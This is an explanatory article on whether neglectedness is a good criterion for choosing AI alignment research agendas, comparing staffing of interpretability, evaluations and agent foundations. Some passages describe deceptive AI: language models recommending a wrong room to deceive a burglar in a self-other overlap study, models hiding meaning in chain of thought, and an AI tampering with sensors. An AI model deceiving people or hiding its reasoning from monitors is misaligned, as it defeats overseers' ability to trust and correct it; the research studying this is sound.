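# Neglectedness as a criterion for choosing AI alignment research problems

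## How importance, neglectedness and tractability are scored

AI alignment research is work on getting AI systems to do, or at least try to do, what the people who build and use them want. It divides into research agendas, lines of work with shared aims or methods. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Others write evaluations (evals), which test what a model can do or tends to do. A much smaller group works on agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents, goals and optimisation are, which they hope will help align very capable systems.

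Anyone choosing between these agendas has to guess where one more person would do the most good. Some alignment researchers guess using a method from effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to decide how to do good with limited time and money. They ask how much good solving the whole problem would do (importance), how few people or dollars already go to it (neglectedness), and how much of it further effort would solve (tractability). Neglectedness is the contested criterion, at least for research.

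The three factors come from Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving. It has used them since its "earliest days", according to its article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. Its own version is qualitative. All else equal, it prefers causes that get less attention from others, especially other major philanthropists, and causes where a funder has clear ways to contribute to significant progress.

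80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, turned the factors into quantities. It did most of this work in 2017, with help from Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute, a now-closed research group at Oxford. Tractability, previously scored qualitatively, became the share of a problem that people would expect to solve by doubling the resources devoted to it. 80,000 Hours also stopped counting effort that helps with a problem only by accident, because this had proved impractical.

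### The three ratios

The current statement of the method is 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, which uses the names "scale" for importance and "solvability" for tractability. Each factor is a ratio:

- importance = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources
- neglectedness = proportional increase in resources ÷ extra person (or dollar)

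Multiplying the three ratios cancels the middle terms and leaves good done per extra person, which is the marginal impact the chooser wants to know. The neglectedness ratio is 1 divided by the number of people in the field, since one more person is a 10% increase for a field of 10 and a 1% increase for a field of 100.

Defining tractability in terms of doubling avoids counting neglectedness twice. A person asked informally how easy a problem is may well answer "easy, because nobody has tried", and an empty field then scores well on both neglectedness and tractability. Asking about a proportional increase removes the size of the field from the tractability question.

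Problems differ widely on these measures. 80,000 Hours puts annual spending on global health at about $300 billion and spending against factory farming at under $100 million. It therefore scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two points represent a factor of ten, and adds the scores instead of multiplying the raw numbers. For neglectedness, a problem with at most one full-time worker scores 12, one with 10 staff scores 10, one with 100 scores 8 and one with 1,000 scores 6. Funding is scored the same way, with $1 million a year at 10 and $10 million at 8. If the scores for people and money differ, the lower one counts, so an agenda with 100 staff and $100 million a year, much of it perhaps spent on computing, would score 6. Unless a comprehensive search shows otherwise, 80,000 Hours assumes that at least $1 million a year already goes to any problem, which in practice caps the score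 at about 10.

### Why a tenth of the people means ten times the impact

The equation formed by multiplying the three ratios is true by definition. Comparing a small field with a large one while holding tractability fixed adds a substantive assumption. The comparison is valid if returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of effort adds the same amount of progress.

Let *s* be the share of the problem that each doubling solves. Progress with *N* people is then

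P(N) = s · log₂(N) + a constant,

and its slope, the progress from one more person, is

dP/dN = s ÷ (N · ln 2) ≈ 1.44 · s ÷ N.

If solving the whole problem is worth *V*, one more person adds about 1.44 · V · s ÷ N. For two problems with the same *V* and *s*, marginal impact is therefore proportional to 1/N. *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, a chapter of 80,000 Hours' current career guide, presents the same result without calculus. Doubling a $1 billion effort costs $1 billion and doubling a $10 billion effort costs $10 billion, yet both produce the same proportional progress.

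Two hypothetical agendas, one with 10 people (neglectedness 10) and one with 100 (neglectedness 8), illustrate the scoring. Completing either would cut the risk of human extinction by 0.1% (importance 12), and doubling the number of people on either would solve 10% of its problem (tractability 6). The small agenda totals 12 + 6 + 10 = 28 and the large one 12 + 6 + 8 = 26. On 80,000 Hours' conversion table, a total of 28 means that one extra person reduces existential risk by 0.001%, and a total of 26 means a tenth of that. Exact logarithms give a similar ratio of 9.6, since an eleventh person would solve 1.38% of the small agenda's problem and a hundred-and-first would solve 0.144% of the large one's.

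80,000 Hours, which built the rubric, has "a reasonable level of confidence" in a ranking only when the totals differ by 4 points or more, a factor of 100 in impact. It regards a gap of 3 or less as closer to a toss-up. By that standard, a tenfold difference in headcount is not enough to settle a choice between otherwise equal agendas, and an error of one row in scoring importance or tractability would cancel it out. 80,000 Hours also says it does not believe the largest gaps its own scores produce, which run to a factor of 10,000.

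In a note on malaria, 80,000 Hours points out that the period over which spending should be counted depends on the kind of solution. Bednets last about two years, so the value of another net depends on spending within that period. A vaccine is a one-off solution, so everything ever spent on finding one counts. Most alignment problems look more like the vaccine. If so, a problem that 10 people have worked on for ten years and one that 100 people have worked on for one year have each received 100 person-years of work. Another person-year should be worth about the same on either problem, even though today's headcounts would put their neglectedness scores two points apart.

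### Reasons and caveats

80,000 Hours favours neglected problems mainly on the grounds that people take the best opportunities first. Mass immunisation of children is extremely effective, but governments and large foundations already fund it, so a new donor will rarely find an opportunity to do so. According to the 80,000 Hours career guide, expanding vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa in the 2000s would have saved a life for about $300 in 2025 dollars, while the cheapest life-saving programmes now cost around $3,000 per life. For research, the guide cites "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", which found diminishing returns in work on crop yields, medicine and semiconductors. That evidence is more relevant to alignment than the cost of vaccination, but it comes from large, mature fields, and the guide acknowledges that returns may increase while fewer than 100 people work on an issue.

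Working on a problem nobody has tried also has value of information, because the problem could turn out to be more solvable than people think, and the first attempts are how anyone would find out. This argument does not depend on logarithmic returns, but it applies more strongly to the first few researchers than to the fiftieth.

80,000 Hours warns that neglectedness is a good guide only if others neglect the area for bad reasons. By default, it assumes they often do, because society's mechanisms for doing good are far from efficient. One common bad reason is that most people place little value on those who would benefit, such as future generations. This plausibly explains why society neglects a cause, but it is less convincing for a choice within alignment research, where many of the people who passed over an agenda share the aims of those who took it up. Areas can also be neglected for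 good reasons. Few institutes work directly on preventing ageing, for example, partly because many scientists believe the problem is very hard.

Definitions can also distort the scores. "Combating malaria" will look more pressing than "global health" because malaria is an especially promising part of global health, and a motivated person can make a problem look better by redefining it. Similarly, interpretability as a whole may be crowded while four people work on one technique within it. Scoring importance and neglectedness for the same problem guards against this, because a four-person topic then gets credit only for the good that solving that topic would do.

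Counting the people who work on a problem misses indirect and future effort. 80,000 Hours thinks that most progress against ageing probably comes from general biomedical research, not from people who set out to prevent ageing. It handles this by counting only direct effort and lowering the tractability score where others have already tried the promising approaches. It has no general solution for future effort, but suggests considering where resources are heading as well as where they are now. The Cooperative AI Foundation takes future effort into account in *Research Grants 2025* (2025), a call for research on cooperation problems involving AI. It tries not to fund work that would probably happen soon without its support, such as research with commercial value.

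80,000 Hours' current guidance still includes all of these caveats. The organization adds that its yardsticks for importance don't fully reflect its latest thinking, though it stands by the broad approach.

### From causes to research areas

Nothing in the arithmetic limits it to whole causes. 80,000 Hours invites readers who have already settled on an area to compare projects within it, and gives research into malaria and HIV as an example. In AI safety the best-known early attempt is by Andrew Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, who scored ten areas out of ten on several counts. By existential safety he means preventing AI from posing risks comparable to human extinction. His rows for interpretability and agent foundations are these (evaluations are not among his ten areas):

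| Area | Helpfulness to existential safety | Educational value | Neglect, 2015 | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

For the neglect columns, Critch defines neglect as the technical progress made in an area relative to how much he thinks is needed, not as headcount. He calls all his scores "entirely subjective". For example, he gave human-robot interaction, an established field that he would like most AI researchers to join, a 4 for 2020, but remarked that by absolute size he would have said 3. Such a score already includes a judgement of importance, so multiplying it by importance would count importance twice.

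Critch based the two forecasts on who was likely to support each field. He expected companies to pay for interpretability because it would speed up their own product development. Agent foundations had no similar backing. He thought that about half the world's progress in that field came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit with few staff in the area, and he saw little growth in universities. Despite this neglect, he gave agent foundations a low score for helpfulness because he thought its results could be misused unless researchers aimed them at real ethical problems. He called interpretability "a pretty robustly safe and valuable career move".

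Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside used the three factors by name in 2022, in the fifth post of their sequence on "Pragmatic AI Safety". They gave each area one to three dots per factor, shown here as numbers:

| Area | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-averseness | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Honest AI | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Moral decision-making | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Automated moral philosophy | 3 | 3 | 1 |
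| Adversarial robustness | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Anomaly detection | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Interpretable uncertainty | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Trojan horse models | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Transparency | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Machine learning for cyberdefence | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Machine learning for better political judgement | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Cooperative AI | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Hendrycks and Woodside give nine of the twelve areas full marks for importance, so the differences between areas come almost entirely from their neglectedness and tractability scores. Transparency, their name for interpretability, scores poorly on both because it had ample funding and a large community, and in their view researchers had never found a solid approach. Power-averseness, which means training models not to gain more power than they need, had "just a handful of people". They also credited it with plenty of easy technical problems because almost nobody had worked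 on it. This counts neglectedness twice, which the 80,000 Hours definition of tractability is meant to prevent. Agent foundations is not on the list because they included only problems that can be studied through experiments on machine-learning systems.

Neither table is a calculation in the 80,000 Hours sense. Nobody counted staff, and three dots cannot express a factor of 100.

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered roughly $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas, but neglectedness was not a stated criterion for choosing them. The funder said that the list leaned towards areas its grant evaluators knew and was not a ranking by importance or impact. The same organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, does apply the criterion to biomedical research. According to *Our Funding Criteria*, its biomedical team often measures neglect by comparing the funding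 a disease receives with the years of healthy life lost to it. This may be harder to do for AI because too many areas are neglected for the criterion to separate them. Coefficient Giving has said that perhaps most activities that would improve the outcome of advanced AI have no significant project behind them, mainly because funders receive few promising applications.

Open Philanthropy cites neglect as a supporting reason in *TAIS RFP* (2025), its detailed guide to the 21 areas. It restricted one topic to encoded reasoning, where a model hides meaning in its written chain of thought, for reasons that covered all three factors. Other researchers had neglected the problem, and it seemed both riskier and easier to fix than related ones. For new approaches to aligning superintelligence, the funder noted how little effort had gone in relative to the problem's importance, but it set a high bar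 for proposals. It set the same bar for foundational research on the nature of agency, the topic on its list closest to agent foundations, because the subject had long had an intellectual appeal "out of proportion to its tractability" and because Open Philanthropy's staff might not be able to tell useful proposals from misguided ones.

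## The case for moving to understaffed alignment research

Critch, Hendrycks and Woodside scored neglect by impression. Stephen McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, tried to count it. He listed 70 organisations that do technical AI safety research, put each in a single category, and estimated its staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs) from team pages, LinkedIn and published work. The final numbers are, he says, intuitive guesses. They come to about 600 FTEs for 2025, against the 300 he had estimated in 2022. The rows that matter here add up as follows:

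| Category | FTEs | Largest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 122 | Anthropic 40, Goodfire 29, Transluce 15 |
| Evaluations | 100 | UK AI Security Institute 50, METR 31, Apollo Research 19 |
| Agent foundations (active groups) | 8 | Dovetail Research 5, CORAL 2, Orthogonal 1 |
| Theoretical AI safety | 4 | Alignment Research Center (ARC) 4 |

Interpretability has about 15 times as many people as agent foundations, a difference of 2.4 points on the 80,000 Hours scale. Evaluations has 12.5 times as many, a difference of 2.2 points. Both gaps were smaller until 2024, when MIRI, which McAleese estimates at 10 people, stopped working on agent foundations.

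### How solid the numbers are

Much of the factor of 15 depends on how McAleese classifies each group. He puts all 40 of his Anthropic researchers under interpretability. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of the field's research agendas, lists separate Anthropic teams for evaluations, for the character of its models and for control, which means limiting the damage a misaligned model could do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has an alignment team as well as evaluators. Google DeepMind's 30 people are in a miscellaneous category even though some of them do interpretability, so the classification both overcounts and undercounts interpretability researchers.

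Three groups outside agent foundations use similar methods. ARC works on mathematical explanations of what neural networks do. Timaeus (8 people) and Simplex (2), both counted under interpretability, apply mathematical theory to how networks learn and represent things. Moving all three to a broader "theory" category leaves 112 people in interpretability and 22 in theory, a factor of about 5, or 1.4 points. If only half of the Anthropic staff do interpretability, the factor falls to about 4. The choice between 15 and 5 depends on whether theorists at Timaeus and Dovetail are working on the same problem, which can't be determined from headcounts.

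People are also missing from the list. One commenter noticed that McAleese had revised his figures for past years upwards, and calculated that if the pattern held, the current total would be 50–100% too low. McAleese replied that he had added organisations, and that his new model assumes each one had its present staff from the day it was founded. The ratios would stay the same if every field were undercounted by the same proportion, but agent foundations has only eight people on the list, so a few omissions make a large difference. Five missing agent foundations researchers would bring the factor down from 15 to about 9, while five more in interpretability would hardly change it. John Wentworth, one of the best-known people in agent foundations, is not on the list.

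Arb Research's review groups people by research agenda rather than employer. It estimates 100–200 full-time equivalents (FTEs) for reverse engineering, the branch of interpretability that tries to recover a model's internal algorithm. It gives no estimate for agent foundations, but it lists 1–10 FTEs for each of several neighbouring theory agendas, including natural abstractions, Wentworth's attempt to explain why different minds would arrive at the same concepts. These figures imply that reverse engineering has 10 to 200 times as many FTEs as one of these theory agendas, a range too wide to add much precision. The review also estimates that more than 500 FTEs work, "in some sense", on routinely adjusting models' outputs through training. If that is right, this work is the most crowded part of alignment, ahead of interpretability and evaluations.

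According to *Methodology*, the reviewers' account of how they compiled the review, they used only public information and mostly captured work that somebody could already write a paper about. They also let one person appear under several agendas, so adding the ranges together would count some people more than once. Early-stage theory is the kind of work such a search would overlook, so the true gap is probably somewhat smaller than the published one.

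The gap may also be closing. In June 2026, members of the alignment team at AISI, which runs a funding programme called the Alignment Project, joined with Timaeus to launch Sequent, a nonprofit for under-resourced and mostly theoretical alignment research. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, a newsletter on AI research, Sequent hopes to raise $100–150 million at first and to employ 40–80 people within a couple of years. If it met its hiring target and the number of interpretability researchers stayed the same, the broad theory category would grow from 22 people to between 54 and 94, and the factor of 5 would fall to 2 or less. But the areas Clark lists for Sequent do not include agent foundations. They are scalable oversight (supervising systems that outperform their supervisors), learning theory (the study of how training shapes the way a model generalises, a research area set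 out in AISI's *Learning Theory*), heuristic arguments, game theory and models' personas. Someone who moves into theory because it is understaffed may find that it no longer is, while agent foundations remains as small as it was.

### Why the crowd might be in the wrong place

A gap of 1.4 or even 2.4 points is smaller than the 4 points that 80,000 Hours wants, and neglect counts in an area's favour only if others have stayed away for bad reasons. Most arguments for moving are attempts to show that they have.

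In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth (2024) says he thinks most alignment researchers are "streetlighting", his term for working on problems that are easy to make progress on, whether or not those problems stand between humanity and survival. The term comes from the joke about a drunk who drops his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth takes it as given that most researchers do this, links to other posts that argue for it, and tries to explain how a field could end up that way.

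Wentworth's main explanation is a selection effect. In his example, two new graduates, Alice and Bob, each get a few months of funding. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when the evidence humans see is misleading. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. Alice comes to understand why her problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for governance work. Bob gets some toy results, which he and his funders see as progress, so he stays. Anyone can see that he has produced something, though it is hard to measure whether his work has made human survival more likely. When this happens across a field, many of the researchers who remain are like Bob. Wentworth thinks whole companies are subject to the same effect, because an AI lab that needs a safety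 strategy will pick the adviser whose view of the risks lets it keep building.

Wentworth concedes that on this model the easy problems could still be the right ones, so the selection effect does not show that interpretability is overstaffed. It does weaken the inference that a problem with few researchers is a bad one, because agent foundations would have lost people like Alice however much the problem mattered. It also suggests that the next person like Alice will make no progress either, which in 80,000 Hours' terms means low tractability. Wentworth answers that progress depends on the person. He thinks the work takes roughly the ability and technical training of a physics postdoc, and that the student effective altruism clubs that supply many of the field's recruits rarely attract such people. If he is right, his argument gives a small number of people a reason to move and has little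 bearing on what everyone else should do.

Wentworth's second explanation is psychological. Carol starts on Alice's problem and notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors that humans rely on, which would make some failures undetectable. She briefly wonders whether any solution could work without trustworthy sensors, sees nowhere to begin, and "flinches away" to something easier. Afterwards she may justify the switch by saying that the easier version is useful progress, or that near-term AI systems will solve the hard version later. This probably describes some people, but it is a weak argument, because Wentworth says that a person who is flinching will always find another rationalisation. A researcher who had thought carefully about the hard problem and decided to leave it for later would give the same reasons as Carol, and his model gives no way to tell them apart.

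The essay drew sharp replies on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate takes place. One reviewer called it armchair psychology and said Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of people in MATS, a large training programme for alignment researchers. The same reviewer argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting "is actually correct prioritization by tractability". A second reviewer liked the essay better but thought people could do excellent alignment work by following curiosity and good research taste, without aiming at the hardest problem.

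Under the 80,000 Hours formula, agent foundations, with 15 times fewer people, is the better choice for one more researcher unless its importance times tractability is less than a fifteenth of interpretability's. On the reclassified numbers, the threshold is a fifth. The reviewer could well be right that the difference in tractability is larger than that, since research problems vary a great deal and decades of work on some of them have produced almost nothing. But Wentworth would not dispute that Bob's problem is tractable. He thinks it is unimportant because solving it would remove no likely obstacle to survival. High tractability doesn't help if the solution is worth nothing, so the reviewer also needs to show that the easier problems matter, a question Wentworth leaves to other posts.

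Interpretability may also attract many researchers because it is commercially useful. A company that can see inside its models can debug them and find wasted capacity, and Critch forecast in 2020 that companies would pay for interpretability for these reasons. The staffing loosely fits this explanation, since Anthropic and Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, employ 69 of the 122 people in McAleese's interpretability category. Sceptics on LessWrong answer that interpretability has yet to produce a major advance in capabilities, and that a lab interested only in revenue would assign its staff elsewhere. They attribute the area's popularity to streetlighting, because its projects are well defined and give quick feedback. Career incentives are a more plausible commercial explanation. Interpretability teaches skills that well-paid engineering jobs require, and agent foundations mostly doesn't,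 so interpretability is less risky for a newcomer.

For someone choosing a research problem now, who will pay for the work in future matters more than why researchers were hired in the past. If companies would fund the next interpretability researcher anyway, another person choosing the field adds little, even if commercial demand had nothing to do with how interpretability first became popular.

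In *How Various Plans Miss the Hard Bits of the Alignment Challenge* (2022), Nate Soares of MIRI measures neglect by problem instead of by agenda. He worries about a "sharp left turn", when an AI system's abilities begin to generalise far beyond its training but its alignment does not. He goes through more than a dozen proposals and asks whether each would solve this problem if it succeeded completely. He thinks training AI systems to be truthful would not, because nobody knows how to make truthfulness, or any other goal, survive the turn. In his view, splitting AI into many narrow services sidesteps the problem, while the natural abstractions agenda does address it, though he expects that agenda to fail. He predicts "death by problem not assailed" and compares the field to a pandemic-preparedness effort that spends most of its time getting people to eat healthily.

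On this account, a field could have 600 people and still have almost nobody working on what matters. Soares thought that perhaps three to six people were then pursuing the kind of theory he had in mind. He thought they would need about a century at their current pace, and that fifty people might do much better. He does not want the extra people to come from interpretability, which he exempts from his criticism. He wants humanity to put more effort into it, although he doubts that it can solve the central problem without another plan alongside it. His argument supports adding people to agent foundations, but it does little to show that interpretability has too many.

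The whole case depends on the sharp left turn. Soares presents the opposing view through imaginary versions of two alignment researchers, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, who suggest that the goals an AI learns in training might simply generalise, or that modestly clever training could be enough. He warns that he may be misrepresenting the people he criticises. A reader who finds this opposing view more convincing should score agent foundations much lower on importance, however few people work on it.

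Outsiders can assess neglect more easily than importance or tractability. Anyone can count the names on a team page, but working out how much agent foundations matters could take months, and the next agenda would need the same work again. A low headcount therefore seems to be a reason to look at an area that people might otherwise dismiss without a thought, though it is not enough reason to move there. Ranking agendas by headcount because heads are easy to count is also a form of streetlighting. The factor is easier to obtain than to get right, since moving three small groups between categories reduced it from 15 to 5.

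### AE Studio's "neglected approaches"

AE Studio built its alignment research programme around neglected ideas. It is a software consultancy that had about 150 staff when it turned to alignment in late 2023, and it had been putting its profits into brain–computer interfaces. It published ten ideas that it thought had a reasonable chance of helping, that nobody had explored properly, and that suited its skills, and it invited outsiders to send in more. The ten ranged from copying the brain's mechanisms for empathy to lobbying the US government for research money. Some carried obvious risks, which AE Studio acknowledged. It suggested that the empathy idea was neglected because alignment researchers mostly come from mathematics and computer science and may not know much recent cognitive science. That would count as a bad reason for neglect in 80,000 Hours' sense.

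AE Studio backed this up with a short calculation. Suppose there are *n* neglected approaches and each has an independent probability *p* of being crucial. The chance that at least one is crucial is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With 100 independent approaches, each with a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. With 1,000 it is over 99%. The result depends heavily on each approach's chance of success, which nobody knows. If it is 0.1%, 100 approaches give less than a 10% chance. The calculation supports having people work on all 100 approaches, but a single researcher who picks one has only a 1% chance of success. They still have to compare that with what they could add to a crowded agenda, which the calculation doesn't estimate.

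*The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, the entry on AE Studio's programme in Arb Research's review, lists 15 full-time equivalent staff. That is nearly twice the combined staff of the active agent foundations groups in McAleese's table, which omits AE Studio. The entry describes a search for "negative alignment taxes", methods that make a model both better aligned and more capable. This fits a little awkwardly with the search for neglected work, because companies have every reason to pay for such methods, though perhaps only after someone else has shown that they work.

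Self-other overlap is one product of the empathy idea. Unusually altruistic people show more similar brain responses to their own distress and other people's, and people with psychopathic traits show less similar responses to pain. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, tested whether training a language model to represent itself and others more similarly would make it less deceptive. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in the person involved. In one prompt, the model plans to steal an object and suggests a room to itself. In the other, a burglar called Bob plans the theft and the model suggests a room to him. They ran the model on both prompts, calculated the mean squared difference between its activations at one chosen layer, and fine-tuned the model to reduce it.

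The test used the same kind of story, in which the model knows which of two rooms holds an expensive object, wants to steal it, and has to recommend a room to Bob, who also wants it. Sending Bob to the room with the cheap object counts as deception. Carauleanu and colleagues fine-tuned each of three models five times and tested every version on 250 examples, with objects and rooms that had not appeared in training. The last column shows scores on MT-Bench, a test of general ability scored out of 10.

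| Model | Deceptive answers before | When told to be honest | After fine-tuning | MT-Bench, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% | 7.26, 7.30 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 100% | 100% | 9.4% | 8.81, 8.40 |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 100% | 2.7% | 8.96, 8.50 |

The effect mostly survived changes to Bob's name, the model's objective and the wording of the question. Results were more mixed in two new stories. In a treasure hunt, deception fell from about 100% to zero in the two larger models but stayed at 99.7% in Mistral. In an escape room, it fell from 98.8% to 59.2% in Mistral and to under 7% in the larger models. The models could still nearly always tell their own beliefs from Bob's. In a separate experiment, Carauleanu and colleagues rewarded a simulated agent for luring another to a false target, then trained it for overlap while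 keeping the reward. It then behaved more like an agent that had no incentive to deceive.

These large effects cost very little money to produce. Fine-tuning all three models five times each took about 65 minutes on a single graphics processor. Advocates of neglected areas hope for cheap early discoveries like this.

It is less clear what the models learned. The training prompts were already about stealing objects and recommending rooms, so a model could pass the main test by giving Bob the answer it would give itself, without becoming more honest in general. Carauleanu and colleagues give an example in which the fine-tuned model sends Bob to the correct room but then offers an explanation that makes little sense, that the fork in the other room is "a decoy to mislead others". In Gemma, the overlap measure used for the other two models did not change, and they found an increase in overlap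 only in a different set of layers. They compared the method with an instruction to be honest, which did almost nothing, but not with ordinary fine-tuning on honest answers, which would have been a harder test. They acknowledge that the scenarios were simple, and they left for later the case that worries people most, a model that hides its intentions over a long period.

Even a neglected approach can focus on problems where progress is easy rather than those that matter most. By Wentworth's standard, AE Studio looks more like Bob than Alice, because it has a tangible result on a small problem and nobody knows how much that result bears on the large one.

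The other two papers that Arb Research lists for the programme in 2025 are not about self-other overlap, but AE Studio has not dropped the idea. In 2026 it was still in the active portfolio of the AI Alignment Foundation, a nonprofit that AE Studio set up to back research that other funders neglect. The foundation's funders include AISI and Anthropic, the largest employers in McAleese's evaluations and interpretability categories respectively.

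## The case against using neglectedness to pick research directions

Wentworth, Soares and AE Studio all think that most alignment researchers have misjudged where the important work is. If those researchers have judged well, a low headcount is weaker evidence that an area offers good opportunities. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers an extreme case in which everyone has the same values and information and goes wherever one more person would do the most good. Each arrival uses up some of the best opportunities, so people keep moving until marginal impact is equal in every area that has anyone in it. A newcomer would then do as much good in a field of 100 as in a field of 10. An empty area would probably be worse, since someone would already have moved there if they could do more good there than elsewhere.

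The post assumes logarithmic returns. If *m* is an area's merit (importance times tractability) and *N* is the number of people in it, the impact of one more person is proportional to

m ÷ N.

The impact of adding one more person can be equal across fields only if headcount is proportional to merit, so the field of 100 must have ten times the merit of the field of 10. The claim about empty areas needs a slightly different returns curve, because under strictly logarithmic returns the first person's impact would be infinite and no area would stay empty.

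Real researchers have incomplete information about merit. The table below illustrates how much this matters when one agenda has 100 people and another has 10. The first column gives the share of the gap in headcount, on a logarithmic scale, that reflects a real difference in merit.

| Share of the gap due to merit | Merit of the larger agenda relative to the smaller | Impact of one more person in the smaller agenda relative to the larger |
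|---|---|---|
| None (headcount is random) | 1 | 10 |
| Half | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| All | 10 | 1 |

If *f* is the share of the headcount gap due to merit, the smaller agenda's advantage is the ratio of headcounts raised to the power 1 − *f*. If *f* is one half, McAleese's fifteenfold gap between interpretability and agent foundations gives an advantage of 3.9, and the fivefold gap under the broader definition of theory gives 2.2. Nobody knows what *f* is. It could even be greater than 1, which would mean the smaller field is overstaffed. This could happen if well-informed people had left agent foundations and the rest had stayed because they enjoy the mathematics.

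Neglectedness can mislead even if, as defenders can argue, it only has to separate areas that score equally on importance and tractability. Equal scores show only that the scorer can't tell the areas apart. If two agendas look equally good to a newcomer and one has ten times the staff, the people working on it may know something the newcomer doesn't.

A better reply is that perhaps nobody has looked at the unfunded idea. Many analysts have examined a cheap stock, but a community with few funders may never have examined an unfunded idea. Someone who checks it carefully could be among the best-informed people on it. This seems right for some of the ideas on AE Studio's list, but it is less convincing for agent foundations, which alignment researchers have known about for years.

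### Neglect with an unrelated cause

The post's remedy is to look for neglect that is unrelated to merit. Suppose someone choosing a research area can predict how neglected it will be from how their values differ from other people's. If that difference is unrelated to the area's true merit, the part of the neglect it predicts is as good a guide as the number of people working in the area would be if people had chosen areas at random.

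80,000 Hours' *Neglectedness and impact* (2014) works out how large the benefit should be. Take someone who cares *K* times more than society does about some output, such as reducing animal suffering. Society spends until every kind of investment gives it the same value per dollar, so the money that buys *K* units of this output would otherwise buy a basket of other goods that society values equally. The person values that basket at only one unit. Spending on the output is therefore *K* times better by their standards, regardless of the size of the field. Someone who cares ten times more than average about animal suffering should expect about ten times the return from working on it.

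The result applies to opportunities that society has almost decided to take. 80,000 Hours warns that an opportunity society would never seriously consider could be arbitrarily bad. The right comparison is also with the marginal investor, the person who cares least about the cause but still thinks it worth funding. That person's values may be closer to the chooser's than society's are.

Within alignment, the clearest difference in values is between people who care only about safety and companies that also want better products. Suppose half the value of a company's last interpretability hire is commercial, while a theorist would bring only safety benefits. If the company is indifferent between the two, the theorist would add twice as much safety. That is a reason to prefer theory, but a factor of 2 is well short of 15. The calculation also doesn't apply if the company has never considered hiring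 theorists.

The cause of neglect also affects what a newcomer should do about it. People who don't care about future generations or animals may go on not caring, so an area neglected for that reason probably needs committed workers for a long time. If an area is neglected because people misjudged it, others have good reason to join once someone shows the mistake, so an early experiment or a persuasive article could do more than years of direct work. Alignment researchers mostly share an aim, so when they neglect a problem for a bad reason, the reason is more likely to be a mistaken judgement than a lack of concern.

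### Whether returns diminish

Both the informed-actors model and the remedy assume diminishing returns, but in a very small field, returns may increase at first. In *A cause can be too neglected*, saulius (2020) describes finding animal-welfare problems that almost nobody worked on, such as the treatment of fish used as bait and of rodents fed to pet snakes. The first people in an area have no body of knowledge to build on and no experienced colleagues, and they have to persuade funders to care about something unfamiliar. The lack of competition was therefore not purely an advantage, as it had first seemed.

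The philosopher William MacAskill, in a podcast interview that saulius quotes, says that returns follow an S-curve. Progress is slow while people work out where they can contribute, then speeds up, and only later slows down. MacAskill took this as a reason to concentrate on AI, where others had already done the set-up work, rather than on causes such as war between great powers that he thought might be just as important.

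80,000 Hours thinks returns may increase in fields with fewer than 100 people. That range would include all of agent foundations, with interpretability just above it. Increasing returns could greatly affect a choice between fields. If progress grew with the square of headcount, for instance, one more person would add about ten times as much to a field of 100 as to a field of 10, whereas logarithmic returns would favor the smaller field by about the same factor.

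Economists have a reason to expect diminishing returns in competitive markets. A firm with increasing returns can expand, cut its prices and take customers from its rivals until the increasing returns run out. Research fields lack this mechanism, because researchers in a field that would do better at twice its size can't easily prove this to funders or borrow against future discoveries. In *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, Broi challenges assumptions in effective altruist research, including diminishing returns. In a comment on the forum, he gives the example of a campaign to pass a law, which achieves very little until it has persuaded a majority of members of parliament.

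The usual answer to the problem of set-up costs is that tractability already covers them, since a new area where one more person would achieve almost nothing should get a low tractability score. A commenter replying to saulius suggests scoring tractability for the investment actually planned, because a group of thirty can get past a set-up stage that one person can't. saulius accepts that the formula remains true by definition, but finds it confusing for new causes and points out that it fails for a cause with no resources yet, where any increase is infinite in percentage terms. saulius also considers set-up costs a minor objection, which the value of learning about a new cause can outweigh. But that learning is less valuable if its conclusions are wrong, and people who test only new ideas and fund those with the best first results will end up funding several false positives.

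The fullest defence of diminishing returns is a comment on *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*. Its main points are these:

- Problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude, so a growing field solves fewer of them per unit of effort as it uses up the easy ones.
- Studies find diminishing returns to research across many fields of science and technology, and many effective altruist priorities involve research.
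- Work on lobbying and campaign finance also suggests diminishing returns.
- The best interventions can absorb only so much money, so funders who start with the best have to move on to worse ones.
- Effects have ceilings. Somebody may be able to save a life for $100, but nobody can spend trillions of dollars at that price, because there are not enough people to save, and the risk of extinction can't fall below zero.
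- Effective altruism is small compared with the world, and much of its work consists of taking easy opportunities in areas with diminishing returns.
- Neglectedness has led to successes in practice, where people who use it also look at why an area is neglected.

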